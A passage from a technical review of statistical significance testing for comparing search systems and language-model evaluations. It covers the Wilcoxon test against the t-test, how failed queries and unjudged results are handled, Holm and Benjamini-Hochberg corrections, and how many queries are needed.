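The studies also differ in their source of chance variation. Parapar and colleagues generated new rankings for a fixed set of queries, while Urbano and colleagues generated new queries for a fixed pair of systems. Researchers usually want to know whether a lead on 50 queries would persist on others, and the second approach is closer to testing that.

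Parapar and colleagues (2021) argued that the rival simulation favoured the t-test because it drew scores from standard parametric distributions. Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021) checked this in *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate* by separating the effect of the marginal distributions from that of the copulas. The t-test did equally well with every kind of marginal distribution, including flexible ones that follow the data closely.

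The copula mattered much more for the Wilcoxon test. With average precision, the test's estimated error rate was 5.8% for one common marginal distribution and 15.2% for the Tawn copula. The Tawn copula was the only one of the 11 copula families that could produce skewed differences, and the 2019 simulation selected it for just 22% of pairs. Most simulated pairs therefore had no skewness, which helped the Wilcoxon test, so the original study probably understated the problem.

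Both versions of "no difference" are useful. If a programmer rewrites part of a search engine and wants to know whether the change had any effect, exchangeability is the right null hypothesis and the Wilcoxon test is valid. The simulations by Urbano and colleagues are more relevant to comparing the average scores of two different search engines.

### Extra power and extra errors

The other disagreement is about how much error to accept in return for power. Parapar and colleagues simulated better systems by raising the scores of relevant documents, and found that the Wilcoxon test detected the improvement more often than the t-test or the permutation test. In the 2019 simulations by Urbano and colleagues, the Wilcoxon test had slightly more power for average precision but slightly less for nDCG and precision at 10.

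Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, added evidence from 35 real system runs in TREC's Million Query Track. They treated average precision over all 687 queries as the truth, and by their criterion, 590 of the 595 pairs of systems were different. They then drew smaller sets of queries 2,000 times, and the Wilcoxon test detected more of these differences than the t-test at every sample size.

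This shows that the Wilcoxon test rejects more often on real scores, but the extra rejections could be due to asymmetry rather than differences in the mean. The experiment had no pairs known to be equal, so a test that always rejected would have had a perfect score.

If almost all systems differ at least slightly, false positives in the strict sense are rare, and the more practical risk is choosing the worse system. Urbano and colleagues measured this risk in 2019. With average precision, 50 queries and a true difference of 0.01, the t-test gave a significant result in 9.5% of experiments, and about 7% of those results favoured the worse system. The Wilcoxon test made more errors of this kind.

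Accepting a 6% error rate for a little more power is defensible at 50 queries. But a researcher willing to do that could also gain some power by using the t-test with α = 0.06, and its error rate wouldn't grow with the number of queries. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found no difference in power between the tests in large samples, where the Wilcoxon test's error rate is highest, so with thousands of queries there is no gain in power to justify the extra errors.

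As of early December 2026, Parapar's group does not appear to have replied in print to Urbano's 2026 paper, and retrieval researchers still use the Wilcoxon test. *Q-TIE* uses it for nDCG and the exact McNemar test for correct/incorrect scores. That paper appeared in September 2026, two months after the conference where Urbano presented the case against the Wilcoxon test.

### Whether retrieval scores can be averaged at all

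A separate objection to the t-test is that retrieval scores should not be averaged. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) relies on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of measurement scales. On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere. Celsius temperature is an example, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Stevens allowed averages and standard deviations for interval scales but not for ordinal ones.

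Ferrante and colleagues argue that average precision, reciprocal rank and several other measures are not interval scales, so the t-test should not be used on them. They propose replacing each score with its position in the sorted list of all possible scores. If only the first three results count, reciprocal rank can be 0, 1/3, 1/2 or 1, and these become 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Converting scores to an evenly spaced scale can change which system scores higher. Suppose System A puts the right answer first on one query and misses it on another, while System B puts it second on both. Both have an average reciprocal rank of 0.5, but on the evenly spaced scale A averages 1.5 and B averages 2. When Ferrante and colleagues applied the method to TREC data, about 25% of significance decisions changed on average, some from significant to not significant and others the reverse.

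Ordinal scores do not justify the Wilcoxon test, although some analysts take them as a reason to use rank tests. The Wilcoxon test ranks differences by size, which has no meaning if the scores are only ordinal. Stevens's rules would still allow the sign test and the KS test, because they use only the order of the scores. The evenly spaced scores of Ferrante and colleagues would allow both the t-test and the Wilcoxon test again, and the choice between them would still depend on the symmetry of the differences.

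Other retrieval researchers reject the premise. In a 2020 reply to an article by Fuhr, Tetsuya Sakai argued for a more lenient approach and against treating such rules as settled. Alistair Moffat's *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) argues that a measure's values can represent how useful a ranking is to a user. If there is a good reason for each value, the gaps between values already have meaning, and spacing them evenly would remove information.

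Moffat's argument is stronger when a measure rests on a plausible account of user behaviour. Spacing the scores evenly also involves a judgement about what is valuable. In the three-result example, it gives moving the right answer from second place to first the same value as finding it in third place instead of not at all, and few users would agree with that.

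## Leaving out irrelevant results and failed queries

What an analyst removes before running a test can matter more than the choice of test. Four practices are common in evaluations:

- dropping queries that have no relevant item anywhere in the collection
- dropping queries on which a system returned nothing relevant
- deleting irrelevant or unjudged results from a ranking before scoring it
- giving a failed query a stand-in value, such as a score of 0 or a rank of 11

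A rule for handling queries that the collection can't answer can be fair to both systems, because whether an answer exists doesn't depend on what either system returns. Assigning a fixed stand-in value keeps the query in the comparison. But dropping the queries a system fails on, or deleting its irrelevant results, selects on the outcome, because the system's mistakes determine which data the analyst keeps. Deleting results that haven't been judged for relevance also depends on the output, since a system that finds unusual documents loses more results.

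### One hundred queries

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 queries and each returns ten results per query. System A puts a relevant result first on 50 queries and finds nothing relevant on the other 50. System B does at least as well as A on every query. It also puts a relevant result first on A's 50 successful queries, finds one at rank 3 on 30 more, and finds none on the remaining 20.

The table shows the mean reciprocal rank under six treatments. We assume for the third treatment that ten of the 20 queries on which both systems fail have no answer in the collection.

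| Treatment | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score failures as 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Score failures as rank 11 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Drop the ten unanswerable queries | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Delete irrelevant results | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Drop each system's own failures | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Keep only queries that both answered | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With failures scored as 0, the largest gap between the cumulative curves is at a score of 0, where A has 50% of its queries and B has 20%. D is therefore 0.30 in B's favour, and the large-sample formula gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The Wilcoxon test also favours B, which scores higher than A on 30 queries, the same on 70 and lower on none. The test's exact p-value is 2/2³⁰, or about two in a billion.

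If the analyst drops each system's failures, A has 50 scores of 1, while B has 50 scores of 1 and 30 of 1/3. D is now 30/80, or 0.375, and the p-value is about 0.0003 in A's favour, whereas the same test with the failures included gave strong evidence for B. Accounting for ties would make both KS p-values smaller.

Mean reciprocal rank is the success rate multiplied by the mean reciprocal rank of the successes. For A this is 0.50 × 1.00 = 0.50, and for B it is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Dropping failures discards the success rate and penalizes B for answering 30 queries that A could not. If B had returned nothing for those 30 queries, its average over successes would have risen from 0.75 to 1.00.

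Dropping the unanswerable queries is much safer. Both systems score 0 on them, so removing ten of the 100 queries multiplies both averages by 100/90 and cannot change which is higher. The paired t statistic rises only from 6.5 to 6.7. Dropping every query on which both systems fail cannot reverse the order either, but the averages then depend on which two systems the analyst compared.

Deleting irrelevant results moves B's 30 answers from rank 3 to rank 1. Every success then scores 1, so the reciprocal rank measures only the success rate. It no longer penalizes a system for making the user look through irrelevant results first, which it was meant to do.

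### Why the KS test gives no warning

KS software accepts lists of unequal length, so it compares 50 scores from A with 80 from B as usual. But A's list now covers only the 50 easiest queries, while B's covers those and 30 harder ones. The test correctly detects that the lists differ, but it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to the systems, because it comes from the queries.

A paired test needs two scores for every query, so the analyst has to decide how to handle missing scores. Paired tests in R and SciPy stop with an error message if the two lists differ in length, such as 50 and 80 scores. But if A and B each failed on 20 of 100 queries, and not the same 20, removing the failures from each list would leave two lists of 80. The test would then run without an error, but it would subtract scores that belong to different queries.

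Marking failures as missing instead of deleting them keeps the rows aligned, but R's paired tests then silently drop every query with a missing score. In the example, this leaves only the 50 queries that both systems answered, where every difference is zero, so there is nothing to test.

Keeping only the queries that both systems answered can also reverse a result. Suppose B had put its answer second instead of first on ten of the shared 50. Over all 100 queries, B still leads by 0.55 to 0.50, with a t-test p-value of 0.04. On the shared queries, A leads by 1.00 to 0.90 and scores higher on all ten queries where they differ, so the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.002 in A's favour. Pairing removes differences in difficulty between the two lists, but it still leaves out the 30 queries on which B did better.

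### Queries that no system could answer

Some code-search queries are unanswerable. Roberts and Roberts (2025), in *Which Programming Language and Model Work Best...*, searched one repository of data structures in each of five programming languages. The C repository contains no trees, so no result could be relevant to a question about them. Roberts and Roberts suggest that a larger study should also report a measure that excludes such queries.

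Another solution is to choose answerable queries from the start. Li, Kim and Chandra, in *Neural Code Search Evaluation Dataset*, began with 17,000 popular programming questions from Stack Overflow. They kept a question only if it had an upvoted answer containing code and that code had a match among the 4.7 million methods in their search corpus. This left 518 questions, or 287 after they removed vague ones by hand. None of these rules depends on how well a particular search model performed.

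Such a rule is harder to apply when assessors judge only documents that the systems returned. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes a task in which assessors judged the top 35 documents from every submitted system. The organizers removed eight topics with fewer than three relevant documents and 16 for which assessors had found more than 20% of the judged documents valuable. These rules depend on what all the systems found together, so no single system's failure removes a topic. However, a query with no known relevant document may have one that the earlier systems missed. If a later system finds it, dropping the query removes a genuine win for that system.

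### Failed queries in two code-search studies

Sirres, Bissyande and colleagues compared their search engine, GitSearch, with Google and Baidu in *Augmenting and structuring user queries to support efficient free-form code search* (2018). Twenty graduate students each searched for code for two programming tasks, using GitSearch for one and a general search engine for the other. They wrote their own queries and recorded the ranks of useful results among the top ten.

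For a task about converting images, 75% of GitSearch queries succeeded, compared with 100% for the general engines. The study reports mean reciprocal ranks of 0.89 for GitSearch and 0.84 for the general engines, and concludes that GitSearch did better on this measure. But an engine that fails on a quarter of its queries cannot average more than 0.75 if failures score 0, so the reported averages must leave out failures. Multiplying each average by the success rate gives 0.67 for GitSearch and 0.84 for the general engines, which reverses the order. For the other task, sending emails, the same correction lowers GitSearch from 0.83 to 0.78 and the general engines from 0.96 to 0.86, so the general engines stay ahead.

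The same study posted GitSearch's top result as an answer to each of 25 Stack Overflow questions. People answered only eight of the questions, and their answers averaged 1.13 upvotes, compared with 0.28 for GitSearch's. Averaged over all 25 questions, the figures are much closer, at 0.36 for people and 0.28 for GitSearch.

Li and colleagues make their rule for failures easier to check. Their score sheet gives the rank of the first correct answer for each of the 287 questions, or "NF" (not found) if there is none in the top 50. They also report how many questions each model answered within the top one, five and ten results. Their best model answered 188 questions in the top ten and had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.465. If they had dropped the other 99 questions, the mean would have been at least 0.63, so they must have kept those questions.

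Anyone who reuses the sheet could still get a misleading average, because many programs skip text or missing values when they average a column. In the first six rows, which the paper prints, a model called NCS has ranks of NF, 17, 2, 1, 5 and NF, while one version of a model called UNIF has 1, 31, 5, 5, 22 and 2. If the two NFs are skipped, NCS has an average reciprocal rank of 0.44, against 0.33 for UNIF. If each NF counts as a reciprocal rank of 0, the NCS average falls to 0.29, below UNIF's.

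### Choosing a stand-in value

For reciprocal rank, 0 is the natural score for a failure, because 1 divided by the rank approaches 0 as the answer moves down the list. Assigning rank 11 treats the answer as if it were just below the last result shown. In the 100-query example, this reduces B's lead from 0.10 to 0.07.

Average rank has no natural value for a failed query, so the choice of stand-in value matters much more. With failures at rank 11, A's average rank is 6.0 and B's is 3.6. With failures at rank 101, the averages are 51.0 and 21.6. B is better both times, but the stand-in value accounts for most of the second gap.

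The score given to failures does not affect the KS statistic, as long as it is below the score of every success. It can affect the Wilcoxon statistic, which ranks the differences between the systems by size. If failures score 0, finding an answer at rank 9 instead of missing it raises the score by 0.11, more than the 0.05 from moving an answer from rank 5 to rank 4. If failures count as rank 11, finding the answer at rank 9 raises the score by only 0.02, so it becomes the smaller of the two differences.

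The stand-in rank for a failed query must also be worse than any rank a successful query could get. If one system returns 50 results, a complete failure given a stand-in rank of 11 would score better than an answer at rank 20. The simplest solution is to keep only the first ten results from each system before scoring them.

Numerical codes for missing information can cause similar trouble. In a challenge on searching for biomedical data sets, 86% of the 142,805 entries in the official relevance file were coded −1, meaning "unjudged". According to *Improving average ranking precision in user searches for biomedical research datasets* (2017), changing those codes to 0 or removing the entries raised one of the official measures by 47% on average. The scoring program had apparently penalized unjudged results more than irrelevant ones.

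### Scores that are missing by chance

Sometimes a score is missing for a reason unrelated to the system's performance, such as a power cut or a lost log file. The best solution is to run the query again. If that is impossible, dropping the whole pair is legitimate but wastes the other system's score.

Amro and Pauly (2016), in *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data*, developed a test that uses both the complete pairs and the single scores. It combines two statistics:

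T = √a × T₁ + √(1 − a) × T₂

T₁ is the paired t statistic for the complete pairs. T₂ is Welch's t statistic, which compares the two systems' single scores as independent samples without assuming equal variances. The weight a is 2n₁/(n + n₁), where n₁ is the number of complete pairs and n is the number of queries with at least one score. With 30 complete pairs and ten single scores from each system, a is 0.75. To get a p-value, the method randomly swaps the scores within each complete pair, shuffles the single scores between the two systems and recalculates T.

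Amro and Pauly simulated 10,000 data sets for each of several settings, with 10 or 30 complete pairs and ten single scores on each side. The test's Type I error rate stayed close to 5% in most settings, even with unequal variances, but not when the scores came from a strongly skewed exponential distribution. They also applied the test to 60 hospice patients whose ability to function was scored on their last day of life, the day before, or both. Only nine patients had both scores, so an ordinary paired test would have discarded 85% of the patients.

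The method assumes that scores are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a score is missing is unrelated to its value. Failed queries violate this assumption because their scores are treated as missing precisely when they are low. In the 100-query example, the method cannot produce a result. The complete pairs all have a difference of zero, so T₁ is zero divided by zero, and T₂ cannot be computed because it needs queries that only A answered, and there are none.

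A time-out can belong to either category. If the network went down, the score is missing by chance. If the system was too slow because the query was hard, the time-out is a failure and should be scored as one.

### Results that nobody judged

Large collections contain too many documents for people to judge them all, so TREC assessors judge only the top results from the submitted systems, a method called pooling. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), the standard treatment is to count every unjudged document as irrelevant. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* calls pooling "inherently biased" against systems that did not contribute to the pool, because those systems are more likely to return unjudged documents.

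One alternative is a condensed list, which deletes the unjudged documents and moves the others up. Another is bpref, a measure that Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, designed to use only judged documents. For a query with R relevant documents,

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − N/R)

The sum covers the relevant documents that the system returned. For each one, N is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, up to a maximum of R.

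Suppose a query has two known relevant documents and a system returns five results in this order: irrelevant, unjudged, relevant, irrelevant, relevant. If the unjudged result counts as irrelevant, average precision is (1/3 + 2/5)/2, or 0.37. In the condensed list, the relevant documents move up to ranks 2 and 4, and average precision is 0.50. The first relevant document has one judged irrelevant document above it and the second has two, so bpref is (1/2 + 0)/2, or 0.25. Bpref is on a different scale from average precision, so only differences in bpref between systems are informative.

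Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref on three TREC collections with 73 to 124 system runs each. They randomly removed judgments in 16 steps until 1% remained, and at each step compared the ranking of the systems with the ranking from the full judgments. They used Kendall's τ to measure agreement, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and treated rankings with a τ above 0.9 as equivalent. With a variant of bpref for queries with few relevant documents, τ stayed above 0.9 until half the judgments were gone in the noisiest collection, and until three quarters were gone in another. With average precision, τ fell faster as judgments were removed.

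Unlike random removal, pooling is not fair to every system. Buckley and Voorhees warned that bpref might misjudge a novel system that finds documents for different reasons. Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, made the test more realistic by pooling fewer systems and taking fewer documents from each. Condensed lists had worked well under random removal, but here they were not necessarily better than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. Average precision on condensed lists was still generally better than bpref.

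*Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, 2023) compares these treatments with the correct scores. Those scores were available because three newer systems had returned many unjudged documents on TREC-COVID, a collection of coronavirus research, and assessors later judged them. The table gives nDCG for the top ten results of each system and of the best run from the first round of the original evaluation.

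| System | Top-ten results unjudged | Unjudged counted as irrelevant | Condensed list | After judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best original run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

Both treatments get an important comparison wrong. Counting unjudged documents as irrelevant puts ANCE below the best original run, although ANCE is better. Using the condensed list puts TAS-B above that run, although TAS-B is much worse. A significance test cannot reveal either error, and adding more queries of the same kind would make the wrong conclusions look more certain.

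As a compromise, Fröbe and colleagues propose giving each unjudged document a random relevance grade, based on how common each grade is in the pool and among the system's judged results, and then recalculating nDCG. They repeat this many times to get a distribution of possible scores and use the most likely one. For TAS-B, the estimate was 0.633, which is still too high but closer to 0.555 than the condensed list's 0.705 was.

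They also simulated new systems on three older collections by removing the documents that only one research group had found. Condensed lists had a larger typical error than counting unjudged documents as irrelevant on two of the collections, but a smaller one on the other, where about a third of the unjudged documents were relevant. Neither rule is safe to use without some idea of how many unjudged documents are relevant.

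Reporting a range of possible scores shows the uncertainty. In the 100-query example, suppose that nobody judged the two results above each of B's 30 answers at rank 3. B's mean reciprocal rank is 0.60 if those results are all irrelevant and 0.80 if the top one is always relevant. The condensed list would give only the higher figure. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes such ranges but notes that they have drawbacks, such as sometimes being very wide. The range for TAS-B, for example, ran from 0.481 to 0.871.

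Judging the missing documents is better when it is feasible. Two systems that each return ten results for 100 queries produce at most 2,000 results, and usually far fewer distinct ones. Language models can help with the judging. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2025) removed each team's unique documents from the judgments and used models to fill the gaps. Labels from a small Llama model trained on human judgments allowed a fairer comparison than labels from GPT-3.5, which was only prompted. The analyst should use the same judge for both systems' missing documents and check a sample by hand.

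If no more results can be judged, the analyst should at least report how many results are unjudged for each system. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), the overview of TREC-COVID, considers most comparisons stable when the two numbers are similar, especially if they are small. When they differ greatly, it recommends using a measure that tolerates missing judgments or requiring a larger difference in scores before concluding that one system is better.

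### A defensible procedure

1. Write down the exclusion rule before looking at either system's output. It can refer to the query and the collection, such as "no method in this repository sorts a list", but not to whether a system succeeded.
2. Give every remaining query one row with a score for each system, and score failures as failures. Before running a test, check that the two columns have the same number of scores and that none are missing.
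3. Report the success rate separately from the rank of the successes. A comparison of ranks should use the queries that both systems answered, with a clear statement that it says nothing about the others.
4. Report the main result with and without the exclusions, along with the number of excluded queries and the reasons. If the two results disagree, readers need to know that the conclusion depends on the exclusion rule.

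For the 100 queries, the report would give success rates of 50% for A and 80% for B. B answered the 50 queries that A answered and 30 more. Both systems put a relevant result first on the 50 shared queries, and B's first relevant result was at rank 3 on each of the other 30. B's mean reciprocal rank was 0.10 higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.13.

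## Significance thresholds, repeated tests and the size of the difference

A threshold of α = 0.05 limits the Type I error rate to 5% if the test's assumptions hold, but more than 5% of significant results can be false. Suppose a research group tries 1,000 changes to a search engine, 100 of which help, and its test has 80% power. The test detects 80 of the helpful changes but also flags about 45 of the 900 that do nothing, so 36% of the significant results are false. With 20% power, 69% would be false.

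The 5% significance threshold is a convention. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use it to test whether compressed language models have lost accuracy, but only because many other papers do. A stricter threshold makes sense when a false positive would do more harm, for example by leading to a switch to a slower search engine that is no better, and a looser one when missing a real difference would be worse.

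### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test counts a large difference in either direction as evidence against the null hypothesis. A one-sided test counts only a difference in one direction, which the analyst chooses in advance. If the result is in that direction, the one-sided p-value is usually half the two-sided one. For the eight queries used to explain the Wilcoxon test, the two-sided p-value is 0.055, and the one-sided p-value for a difference in B's favour is 0.027.

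Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the exact McNemar test. This is reasonable because they would release the compressed model whether its accuracy had improved or stayed the same. For most comparisons, a two-sided test is the better default, because a researcher who expects System B to win would still want to know if it was significantly worse. Choosing the side after seeing which system is ahead also doubles the Type I error rate from 5% to 10%.

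Researchers normally read a significant two-sided result as a win for the system with the higher average. Occasionally the true difference is in the opposite direction. Urbano and colleagues call this a Type III error, and found rates of up to 2% for precision at 10, reciprocal rank and small query sets.

### Too few queries, or too many

The smallest two-sided p-value a Wilcoxon test can give with n non-zero differences is 2/2ⁿ. This is 0.0625 for five differences and 0.031 for six, so the test needs at least six to reach significance at 0.05. The exact McNemar test and the permutation test have the same limit. At a threshold of 0.005, all three tests need at least nine non-zero differences.

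Ties don't count towards these totals, so a fairly large test set can still have very little power. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) evaluates controllers meant to make language-model agents more reliable, using 60 tasks per benchmark. A controller that fixed 5% of tasks and broke none would produce the six wins needed for significance in 7.9% of experiments. Detecting this improvement 80% of the time would take 157 tasks.

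With thousands of queries, a statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand found that most tests had close to a 100% chance of detecting even very small differences in large search and recommendation experiments. For example, if the per-query differences have a standard deviation of 0.22, a lead of about 0.005 in mean reciprocal rank is significant over 6,980 queries. System B could gain that much by moving the right answer from second place to first on one query in 100.

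The analyst therefore needs a second threshold, for the smallest difference that matters. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the guide to a tool for checking new versions of a model, applies the two thresholds separately. A significant loss of accuracy blocks the new version only if it exceeds a set tolerance, and a smaller significant loss produces a warning. If there are too few paired results to detect a loss the size of the tolerance, the verdict is "inconclusive". The default tolerance is 5 percentage points, which is too generous for many purposes, and the guide suggests 1 point where a loss that small matters.

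### Choosing among several tests

On those eight queries, the t-test gave a p-value of 0.039, the Wilcoxon and permutation tests 0.055, and the sign test 0.289. An analyst could run all four and report only the t-test. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so picking the smallest p-value raises the overall chance above 5%.

When two tests are each run at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 10%. It is 9.75% if the tests are independent, and lower if both use the same differences, because their false positives then tend to occur together. The chance of a false positive also rises when an analyst tries several measures, subsets of queries or rules for ties and reports the best result, or tests repeatedly as data are added. For example, an analyst who tests after 50 queries and, if the result is not significant, adds 50 more and tests all 100 has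 about an 8% chance of a false positive.

Kübler and colleagues combine results from several benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. They acknowledge that this only guarantees an error rate of at most 15%, although the rate in their simulations was usually lower. This affects one of their most striking results, a drop of 0.29 percentage points in the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. To guarantee a combined error rate of 5%, each test would need a threshold of 0.0167, and none of the p-values is that low. The drop would be significant at 5% if they had committed in advance to the first test, which pools all the questions.

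### Holm's correction

When every comparison belongs in the report, as when a new system is compared with four baselines, Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive among them at or below α. For m comparisons, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on. Once a p-value exceeds its threshold, that comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

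| Sorted p-value | Holm threshold | Result | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant | 0.016 |
| 0.02 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | not significant | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | not significant | 0.06 |
| 0.04 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | not significant | 0.06 |

Only the first comparison is significant. The last p-value is below its own threshold, but the procedure has already stopped. The analyst calculates the adjusted p-values by multiplying the original ones by 4, 3, 2 and 1, in order, and then raising any result that is smaller than the previous one to match it. Without this second step, the last adjusted p-value would be 0.04.

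The guarantee holds because the procedure tests the smallest p-values first. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first true one, at least k comparisons remain, counting that one, so the threshold is at most α/k. The chance that any of the k true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most k × α/k, or α. This argument does not require independent tests.

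The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, provided the dependence between the tests meets certain conditions. Its thresholds for four comparisons are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and all four p-values in the table pass. The procedure is sensible for screening many ideas before a second experiment, but Holm's correction is safer when each result will be presented as a separate claim.

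The correction has to cover every comparison the analyst made. *evalci* reanalyses the published accuracies of nine language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons, so the correction covers all of them, not only the eight between neighbours in the ranking. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours are not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Their uncorrected p-values are about 0.02 to 0.03. Only the overall accuracies were public, so the analysis could not pair the models' answers by question, which would probably have separated more of the models.

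The other five gaps range from 1.5 to 6.2 points but have the same adjusted p-value, 0.0036. The smallest p-value that N random shuffles can produce is 1/(N + 1). With 10,000 shuffles, 36 times that minimum is 0.0036, so the p-values are probably identical because of the number of shuffles, not because the evidence is equally strong.

Analysts can lose less statistical power to the correction by deciding early which comparisons matter. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to its primary tests and labels the rest as exploratory, with uncorrected p-values. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows how much power is lost when every pair is compared. With 100 paired observations, a single test can detect a mean difference of 0.28 standard deviations. With 37 models, there are 666 pairs, and the strictest Holm threshold raises the detectable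 difference to 0.48. Detecting a difference of 0.28 at that threshold would take about three times as many observations.

### What to report beside the p-value

The ten differences used earlier to compare rules for ties were 0, 0, −0.02, −0.03, +0.05, +0.08, +0.10, +0.12, +0.15 and +0.20. The Wilcoxon p-value was 0.039 with the zeros dropped, and the t-test gives 0.027. Neither number tells a reader how much better System B is. These do:

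| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean difference | +0.065 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.009 to 0.121 |
| Queries won, lost and tied by B | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation | 0.83 |

The mean difference should come first because it is in the same units as the scores. Its standard error is 0.0781/√10, or 0.0247, and the interval extends 2.262 standard errors on either side of the mean, where 2.262 is the t value for nine degrees of freedom. If only a lead of at least 0.05 would justify switching systems, this result is inconclusive, because the interval includes leads smaller and larger than that.

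The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation describes the Wilcoxon result on a scale from −1 to 1:

r = (W+ − W−) / (W+ + W−)

Here W+ is 33 and W− is 3, so r is 30/36, or 0.83. Ranking the zeros by Pratt's rule gives 38/52, or 0.73, so the report should name the rule. The correlation can also look impressive when the difference is tiny. Dividing every difference by 100 would leave it unchanged, and a system that wins eight queries and ties on the other 992 gets a perfect 1. The mean difference and the share of ties would reveal both cases. (The Hodges-Lehmann estimate is another useful companion to the Wilcoxon test, since it is in score units.)

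An interval also helps when the result is not significant. An interval from −0.004 to +0.006 shows that two systems are close, whereas a p-value of 0.4 does not show that they are equally good. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its equivalence bounds in advance for this purpose. The usual rule for a 5% error rate is that the whole 90% interval must lie between the bounds.

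Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that confidence intervals based on the normal approximation are usually much too narrow with fewer than a few hundred questions. For instance, a model that answers all 30 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero. The warning applies most strongly to right/wrong scores near 0% or 100%, and less to graded scores.

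### How many queries to run

The first section gave a formula for the number of queries that a two-sided paired t-test needs for 80% power at α = 0.05. With σ for the standard deviation of the per-query differences and δ for the true difference, it simplifies to

n ≈ 7.85 × σ²/δ²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², apart from rounding. A true difference of 1.96 standard errors would be significant in about half of experiments, and adding another 0.84 standard errors raises that to 80%.

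With σ = 0.22, the median in Urbano's TREC data, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes 7.85 × 0.0484/0.0025, or about 152 queries. Having to estimate σ adds about two more. The table shows the effect of changing one part of this plan at a time.

| Plan | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| σ = 0.22, δ = 0.05, 80% power, two-sided α = 0.05 | 152 |
| One-sided test | 120 |
| 90% power | 203 |
| α = 0.005, the first Holm threshold for ten comparisons | 258 |
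| σ = 0.30 | 283 |
| δ = 0.02 | 950 |
| δ = 0.01 | 3,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many queries. A typical TREC set of 50 queries has 80% power only for differences of about 0.087 or more.

The value of δ should be the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ should come from earlier experiments or a pilot. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the number of queries required. With 20 pilot queries and roughly normal differences, the 95% confidence interval for σ corresponds to between 0.6 and 2.1 times the estimated number. Using the pilot's observed difference as δ is worse, because if that difference is too large by chance, the main experiment will be too small.

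For right/wrong scores, σ² is approximately the share of questions on which exactly one system is right. Wang found that for many pairs of language models this share is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. At 50% accuracy, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 4,900 questions. Two versions of one model disagree much less. Kübler and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed 4% to 9% of the results. At 9%, detecting the same difference would take about 1,770 questions. Rerunning the original model changed 1.3% of the results, so some disagreement is normal even between runs of the same model.

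### Recent guidance for language models

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 agrees on pairing, but there are other ways to gain power. Wang recommends averaging several answers to each question, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. With K answers per question, the variance of d is

variance between questions + (variance between answers)/K

Wang found that in paired comparisons, the variance among a model's answers to the same question was usually larger than the variance between questions. On HumanEval, averaging over repeated answers reduced the difference needed for significance from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. Averaging cannot remove the variation between questions, so the number of questions still limits the precision of a comparison on a small benchmark.

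Kübler and colleagues instead suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found that 5,604 were always right or always wrong. Removing such questions nearly halved the test set and kept 89% of the changed results for one compressed model and 86% for another. This saves computing time, but the accuracy change on the remaining questions is not the accuracy change on the full benchmark. Removing these questions could also hide new errors on ones that the original model always got right.

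NVIDIA recommends McNemar's test over a t-test on overall accuracy, arguing that questions where the models agree dilute the signal. That objection does not apply to a paired t-test. For the 200 classified items discussed earlier, the paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.014 and the exact McNemar test gives 0.023.

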